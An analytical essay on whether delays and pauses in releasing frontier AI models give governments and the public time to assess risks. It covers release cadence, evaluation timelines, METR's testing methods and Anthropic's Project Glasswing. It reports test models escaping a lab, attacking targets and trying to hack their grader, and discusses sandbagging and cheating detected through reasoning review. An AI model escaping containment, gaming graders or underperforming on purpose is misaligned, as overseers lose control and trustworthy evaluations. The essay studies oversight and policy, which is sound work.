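# Release delays and pauses for frontier AI models: whether they give governments and the public time to assess risks

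## What release delays and pauses are, and the case for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build them, and each largely decides for itself when to train a new one, when its own staff may use it and when everyone else may. A release delay is a period when a company withholds a finished model from general use. A training pause is a halt to training new or stronger models, during which existing models can stay on sale. Advocates of both want to give developers time to test and secure their models, governments time to decide what to require, and the public time to have some say. People disagree about whether anyone can make use of that time, who gets it, and how long it lasts before a competitor ends it.

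On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first phase of training, when a model learns from very large collections of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wants to use the six weeks or more to protect the model's weights and to work on alignment, which is getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him leaving open a longer delay if he is not satisfied by January.

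The model Anthropic postponed did not exist yet, so there was nothing to release, and customers keep the models they have. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) nevertheless described the step as a pause in general release. This is an easy mistake to make, but it matters because a developer can halt one stage of a model's development or release while nearly everything else continues.

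### What a delay holds back at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division is too coarse for judging delays, because "external" covers government testers, chosen business partners and any member of the public who pays for access.

A pause in training is the most far-reaching kind of delay, because nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that hasn't been trained. But customers and the company's own researchers can still use existing models, and the researchers can keep improving their methods and may start the postponed run from a better position. Companies can also set a safety requirement that they must meet partway through training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for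 frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. At "High", OpenAI delays deployment until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

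Next comes testing, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do serious harm, for example in hacking or biology. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares company policies that schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. A company that holds a model at this point keeps it from customers and most staff, but the model still runs during tests and can cause harm then. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI test models escaped a lab environment, got onto the open internet and hacked another company's systems. A longer wait before release would not have prevented this, because the models were still being tested.

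A release delay does not restrict internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before the public has it. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), at least one AI company told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. To delay internal deployment, a company would have to stop its staff from using the model, above all for building its successor. Anthropic has promised a small, partial delay of this kind. According to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may still use the new model for other work in those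 two weeks, and they may use older models for the capabilities research. Häggström, a mathematician who signed the 2023 letter described below, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate.

Government officials may be the next to assess a model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval customer by customer. A delay at this point keeps outside customers waiting while the company continues to use the model and train the next one. It gives officials time to assess the model, but the public learns what they found only if they publish it.

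In a trusted-partner preview, only selected organisations may use the model. The usual purpose is defensive. A firm that maintains widely used software can use the model to look for flaws in that software before attackers have the same tool. The preview also gives partners a commercial head start. Previews are one form of staged release, in which a developer gives access to larger and larger groups, or releases stronger and stronger versions, with checks between the steps.

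After general release, anyone can use the model, but it still runs on the company's computers. The company can therefore watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It loses those powers once it publishes the weights, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. A developer can delay only the release of the weights and still offer the model as a hosted service.

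Whether to pause development or delay release depends on the harm in question. A release delay directly addresses misuse by criminals who would use the model as customers. It does little to stop a company losing control of its own systems, because that danger arises before release. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, is mainly concerned about loss of control, so wants worldwide restrictions on development and treats deployment as secondary.

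### Four premises

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, makes the basic argument that safety work takes time and developers need enough time at each stage. Applied to holding a model back, this argument rests on four premises. Each is a factual claim that might hold for hacking but not for biological weapons, or for software companies but not for parliaments.

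1. Models arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that legislating becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a model generation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello. What would test the premise is a comparison of calendars, with the gaps between releases on one side and the days that testers, agencies and legislatures need on the other. Even a bad mismatch has remedies besides delay, such as more testers or earlier access for them.

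2. Nobody can undo some of the harms after release. The relevant evidence is what happened when developers tried to repair or withdraw a model, how quickly copies spread, and whether the damage lasted. If companies usually catch problems in hosted models within days, at little cost, then releasing and repairing may beat waiting. Open weights are the hard case.

3. People can turn the time into knowledge or defences. Here one wants the record of particular delays: software flaws found and fixed, test results that changed a decision, rules that a government adopted. A list of things that happened during a delay is weak evidence by itself, since much of it might have happened anyway. Some problems also show up only when a great many people use a model, and no amount of waiting reveals those.

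4. The delay will hold long enough. This turns on the follower lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others making it widely available. Past dates on which rivals and open-weight developers matched a leading model would test it, together with any record of theft or leaks.

The third and fourth premises are in tension. Let D be the number of days a developer waits between reaching a capability and releasing it, L the follower lag, and T the days that the useful work needs. The capability becomes widely available after the shorter of D and L. That interval is the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare, and the work gets finished only if T fits within it. A developer can lengthen the buffer by increasing D, but only until D reaches L. Waiting longer than that gives the public no extra time, although holding a model back may lengthen L somewhat, because rivals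 can learn from a released model. T varies enormously. Fixing one flaw in one program might take days, while setting up a new regulator takes years.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. Failing that, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

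They also proposed how to use the six months. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make a compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulatory authorities, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm, and fund technical safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explains that systems already on the market and AI research in general would continue. It suggests using computing power as the measure, so that a pause could apply to any training run above some threshold.

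Two of the organisers' answers are in tension. They said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but when asked what they expected to achieve in that time, they conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". By their own account, then, T was larger than D in the terms above. They argued that a pause would channel political will towards the longer job, which is a reasonable hope but a much more modest claim than the letter's.

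No such pause followed. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signers and cited congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in the institute's *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He also listed an American executive order on sharing safety test results, a declaration that 28 countries signed at the first global AI safety summit, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act.

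It is hard to say how much of that the letter caused. The institute has an interest in crediting the letter, and ChatGPT had already drawn legislators' attention to AI. The episode provides almost no evidence on whether a pause works, because nobody tried one. It does show that governments could begin making rules while training continued. Aguirre complained that the technology had moved faster than governments had.

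### Why wait now, if not in 2023

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense but that slowing down now makes a great deal of sense. His reason, given under "Why Pace?" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), concerns the third premise, which is about how the extra time would be used. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. It would also leave more time for public deliberation.

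Two developments persuaded Amodei of the urgency. First, he says progress has sped up drastically since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the July incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wants companies and governments to coordinate on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models' capabilities grow, without stopping development.

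The argument is good for alignment research, because a researcher who wants to know why models deceive needs a model that deceives. It is much weaker for the rest of the 2023 programme. Training auditors, setting up a regulator and writing liability rules take years, and none of them requires a dangerous model. A government that had used 2023 for that work would have been better equipped in July 2026. If stronger models are more useful to study, there is also always a case for waiting one more generation before slowing down. Amodei's argument needs a period in which models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them but not yet capable enough to do irreparable damage. The July incident is evidence that this period has begun, and also that it may be short.

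The delays on offer are also too short for the argument. He speaks of a year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks that even two years would fall far short. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

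Other critics distrust Anthropic's motives for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks why the industry should police itself at all. After Anthropic wrote in favour of having the option to pause, a blogger argued similarly in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a halt is convenient for a company whose revenue would continue through it. These are good reasons for someone outside the company to check how it uses a pause, but they don't bear on whether alignment researchers could use the time.

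### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,134 signers at launch and 1,171 later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers said that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

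*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the letter's signers want a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. The headline on the report ABC11 carried nonetheless said employees were calling for a slowdown. That reading had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden.

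The statement is evidence mainly about the fourth premise. Its signers say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They see models before the public does, and they do not expect one company's restraint to be enough. A comment by one signer, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, is relevant to the first premise. He wrote that at the current pace, new models that significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment will appear "every couple of weeks", and that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up. Carroll is well placed to make this forecast, and readers can check it against the release record.

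Nearly four months later, in mid-November, Leicht wrote that no one yet knew what pacing meant in practice or how to implement it. He expects politicians to want a slowdown soon anyway, and thinks that without a worked-out method they will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two labs or banning the deployment of new models.

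## How often frontier models arrive and how long testing takes

The table below lists when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released their main frontier models in 2025 and 2026, for comparison with Carroll's forecast of a significantly riskier model "every couple of weeks". It leaves out small and cheap versions, changes to a model's tone, and o3-pro, which runs on the same underlying model as o3. It includes two models from Flash, Google's lighter tier, because Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the previous flagship on most benchmarks, according to WaveSpeed's *Gemini 3.5 Pro and Flash*.

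Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the latest from a copy in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The two earliest come from the unofficial timeline AI News Today, the GPT-5.5 date from Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026*, and the GPT-6 Astra date from Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. The Google dates come from Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) and Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*.

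"By" before a date means the model was released on or before that date. For the Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro, the date is usually the day METR added its measurement to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR posts a result only once a model is public, so the release may have come weeks earlier.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27); o3 (Apr 16) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (by Apr 4) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public preview (Apr 4) |
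| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (early Aug); GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 19); GPT-5.2 (by Jan 10, 2026) | Claude Opus 4.1 (by Aug 6); Claude Sonnet 4.5 (by Sep 30); Claude Opus 4.5 (by Dec 19) | Gemini 3 Pro (by Feb 3, 2026) |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5); GPT-5.4 (Mar 5); GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Claude Opus 4.6 (by Feb 20); Claude Mythos Preview (by May 8) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb); Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19) |
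| Jul–Dec 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9); GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3); GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | Claude Mythos 5.2 (by Nov 9) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (Jul 21); Gemini 4 (by Dec 3) |

From GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, OpenAI's releases came 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days apart, an average of 57. In 2025, nearly four months passed between o3 and GPT-5. METR's dates for six Claude models between April 2025 and May 2026 are 80 days apart on average, but METR skipped some releases, including Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic actually released models more often than that. Google's two Flash models came 63 days apart.

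The three companies together released 13 of the listed models between February and early December 2026, or about one every 25 days. Adding Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1, which the table lacks, shortens the average gap to about three weeks. That is a little longer than Carroll's "couple of weeks", but he was forecasting, and counting other developers' models would shorten the average further.

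Testing can still last longer than the gap between releases, because a company can test its next model while it sells the current one, and can have several models in testing at once. The number in testing is roughly the length of a test divided by the gap between models. At the 2026 pace, four weeks of testing per model would keep OpenAI's testers busy about half the time, and an outside group that covered all three companies would always have at least one model to test. With six months per model, OpenAI would have about three models in testing at once, and the outside group would have about seven. Thorough testing is therefore possible even when releases are frequent, but it takes more staff and computing power, and each model is older when it comes out.

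Google has shown that a company can hold back a model for months when it wants to. In May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in internal testing and would ship in June. On August 12 it was still unreleased and in testing with partners, according to EvoLink's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026). Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in the meantime. Safety may not have been the reason for the delay, but Google evidently considered the delay acceptable.

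### How much time testers get

The best-known evidence that testers get too little time is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and the short windows applied to both staff and outside groups. OpenAI released o3 five days after the story appeared.

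These sources were anonymous and described one company at one time. METR's posting dates provide a rough independent check. METR estimates that one of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. It posted results for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released each model, so it must have had access beforehand. It posted its GPT-5.3-Codex result 15 days after release and its GPT-5.4 result 36 days after release, which was 13 days before GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's newest model. METR had posted nothing for GPT-5.5 when it updated its list on May 8. It attributes some of these lags to its own limited capacity, so a longer release delay would have helped only if METR had staff free to use it.

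Even when a model is tested before release, the public may not learn the results before release or soon after the tests. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and published them on November 9, 47 days later. It tested an early snapshot through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a researcher. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

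European regulators have specified how long testing should take. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives those developers one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers what the Act calls systemic risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

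Companies that sign the Code agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example for most risks and methods but doesn't require it, and a company can argue that a familiar test needs less. Signatories must also carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. They must give qualified outside evaluators adequate time and access, unless the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

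Twenty business days is four weeks, which is at least twice METR's minimum and far longer than the few days in the Financial Times report. It also fits within every gap between OpenAI's releases in 2026, although GPT-5.4 came exactly four weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex. A company following the Code's example could therefore have released models just as often, provided each was finished and ready to test by the time the previous one was released.

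### Which parts of a test are slow

Dangerous-capability evaluations differ by subject, but most need tasks that stand in for a harmful activity, a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, a human result for comparison, and a review of what the model did. METR's measurement of time horizons is a good example because it includes cybersecurity tasks and METR has described the procedure in detail. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than how long the model works.

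METR first connects the model to tools and software that let it act over many steps, and learns how it behaves. It then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the best setup and remove failures unrelated to ability. Next it runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for about 1,000 runs. In theory these take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart. Software and staff then flag runs in which the model may have got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and several people review them and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the model's success to how long each task takes a human, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

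More computers would shorten the test runs, which take a day and are already the quickest part of testing. The other parts are slow for various reasons, and delaying a release helps with only some of them.

**Building tasks.** METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and they became too easy for newer models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Its November update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

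To compare models with humans, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the same tasks. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of the tasks themselves. Twenty specialists working full time would need four weeks. Hiring more would shorten this, but each attempt would still take at least four eight-hour days.

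Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. A model may fail a test because it lacks a skill, or because the tester gave it poor tools or a bad prompt, so poor testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Signatories to the EU Code agree to match the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model. This is hard to do in a few weeks of testing, because attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Elicitation also has no clear end point, so testers can only report that further effort stopped producing better results.

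Longer tasks produce longer transcripts to review. AI can flag passages for attention, but METR still has several people check the flagged runs before it finalizes a score.

Evaluators could build tasks and time people on them before a new model exists, if someone paid for the work. A government that wanted faster assessments could buy a stock of difficult tests in advance, without asking any company to wait. Elicitation and reading transcripts require the model or something close to it, so these are the steps where a delay is useful.

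### What extra time would not fix

Rerunning a test that a model has already mastered provides no new information. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 100% on ExploitBench (a hacking test), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a reasoning test), and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a mathematics test). A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do, so it cannot support a safety argument that depends on the model being unable to do something, however long the tester has. A delay would help only if it were long enough for someone to build a harder test, and tests would then have to be hard enough for the next model too.

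Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, and behave better or perform worse than they otherwise would. Performing worse on purpose is called sandbagging. In 2025 METR looked for it in GPT-5 by having AI review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that this review helped it conclude that sandbagging was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist raised METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. These checks depended on access to the model's reasoning and to people who knew how OpenAI had trained it. A tester without either could run the same tasks for another month and still not know whether the model was changing its behaviour because it was being tested.

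Limits on what evaluators can publish also restrict what outsiders can assess. METR saw far more internal information for a deeper study of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. More time before release would not have let outsiders read that evidence.

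Some faults appear only when a model is in use. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. This slightly supports releasing models and fixing faults as they appear, at least for minor updates with mild faults. It doesn't support doing so with a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a week of access might be enough to get that help.

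### How far the frontier moves during a delay

METR's latest estimate allows a rough calculation of how far the frontier advances during a delay. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that rate continues and the frontier's time horizon is H today, it will be H × 2^(t/3.6) after t months. The best public models reach about 27 hours, so the frontier would reach about 54 hours after a delay of 3.6 months.

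| Time elapsed | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 28 hours |
| 20 business days | 19% | 32 hours |
| 30 days | 21% | 33 hours |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times as long | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times as long | 272 hours |

While a developer holds a model back, the developer and its rivals keep building more capable ones. If unreleased models follow the same trend as public ones, a model held for 30 days, the length of the American government's review window, would be about a fifth behind the frontier when evaluators finish their report. That gap seems acceptable in return for knowing what the model can do. After six months, the model's horizon would be less than a third of the frontier's. The report would still be useful to anyone deciding whether to release that model, but of little use as a guide to what the company's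 own staff were working with by then.

For testing alone, small, frequent steps with a fixed wait before each release may be better than large, rare ones. If a company releases a model every two months and holds each one for 30 days, customers are always 30 days behind, but by the same arithmetic each model's horizon is still about one and a half times that of the last. If it releases a model every six months, each horizon is more than three times the last. Evaluators would have longer to test each model, but they would have a much bigger jump to assess and could rely less on what they had learned from the previous model. Signatories of the EU Code don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, but less of it applies after a bigger jump.

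ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over 30 days between about 19% and 23%, and growth over six months between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizons are much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, and nobody outside METR can test this. The right-hand column of the table therefore deserves less confidence than the middle one.

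A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy tasks. A 21% longer horizon does not mean 21% more danger. But hacking has clear measures of success, so the trend is probably a better guide there than for persuasion or the practical side of biology.

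### Testing before the model is finished

Testing can start before a model is finished, because developers save copies throughout training that evaluators can test. Signatories of the EU Code already agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a wider group of users. A worrying result should lead to a broader or deeper assessment. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 similarly used an early snapshot.

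Testing an early copy of the model is a good answer to the complaint about scheduling. Evaluators can set up access, find the right tools and repair broken tasks on that copy, then focus the final check on what has changed. Much of the one to two weeks that METR needs would be over before the final testing period began. A test that finds a dangerous skill halfway through training is also more useful than one that finds it after the company has scheduled the launch, because the company can still change course.

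Continuous testing doesn't remove the need for a final check, because later training can add abilities that an early copy lacked. Developers also often finish the safeguards last, and nobody can test whether a filter resists attack until it exists. The Code seems to accept this. It allows the lighter tests to be automated and to fall short of its standards of rigour, but signatories must still complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market. When developers don't disclose everything to outsiders, they mostly do the continuous testing themselves. For outside evaluators to do it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to give them access to training runs for months, which risks leaks.

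Continuous testing also makes pauses during development more important than the wait before release. A bad result during training calls for a halt to training or internal use, because a few weeks' wait before release comes too late to be the main safeguard. Testing throughout doesn't ensure such a halt unless the company has decided in advance which results would make it stop. If it has agreed to stop on those results, the final wait can be short, perhaps the four weeks in the Code's example.

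## Early access for defenders before the public

A release delay can reduce risk even if testing reveals nothing new about the model. In a trusted-partner preview, software maintainers can use the model to find and repair flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers who get the model later. The repairs are likely to include flaws that attackers would have found, because two people who search the same code with the same model will often find the same flaws.

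Early access reduces risk only as fast as people repair the flaws that defenders find. If defenders confirm v flaws a day and repair r, then after D days they have repaired r × D flaws, and (v − r) × D known flaws are still open. When v is larger than r, a longer delay allows more repairs but also lengthens the list of open flaws, which would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

### The adaptation buffer

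Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Frontier models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to keep a given capability from terrorists forever would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

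Besides holding models back, society can lengthen the buffer through forecasts that warn of a capability before it exists. In the first section's notation, F days of warning give society F days plus the shorter of D and L. Warning doesn't make customers wait for a model, but defenders can't search their code with a model that doesn't exist yet. Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

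In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already called for similar work. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent, and they look for measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For hacking, these might be policing, fixing software flaws, and keeping backups so that a hospital can restore its records. Early access to a model mostly helps with fixing flaws, since police and hospitals can start their work without it.

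### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers routinely keep dangerous knowledge private for a while. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. According to the May 22 update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. Until they do, they remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch to work out what was wrong.

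Holding back a model applies the same idea to a tool that finds thousands of flaws, but it is harder to organise. Someone reporting a single flaw knows which maintainer to tell, and a deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report. A model developer can't list everyone who ought to prepare, and usually doesn't commit to a date. The two waiting periods can also run one after the other. If a company finds a flaw on the last day of a preview, the 90 days for repairing it begin that day. Secrecy works only until someone else finds the same flaw or a rival builds an equally good model.

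### Project Glasswing

The main test of early access began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work under a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom; the network and security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

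Anthropic had already used the model to find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

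By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

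It gave much fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| People confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
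| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers include 175 that it had not checked, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530, or about 1% of what the model had flagged. These figures are early, and Anthropic expected many more patches before the 90 days ran out. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them.

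### Why repair is slower than discovery

According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. This average is hard to reconcile with 75 patches for 530 reports, unless most of the reports were very recent or the average excludes unpatched flaws. It also measures the time for a single flaw, and maintainers have a queue of them to patch.

Before a report goes out, someone at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes up the findings. The maintainer, who is often a volunteer, then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to test and install it. Many maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Several partners now also use the model to write patches,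 which should help, but somebody still has to check them.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, though Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were, so the comparison is rough. The businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so a good deal of repair work evidently didn't need early access.

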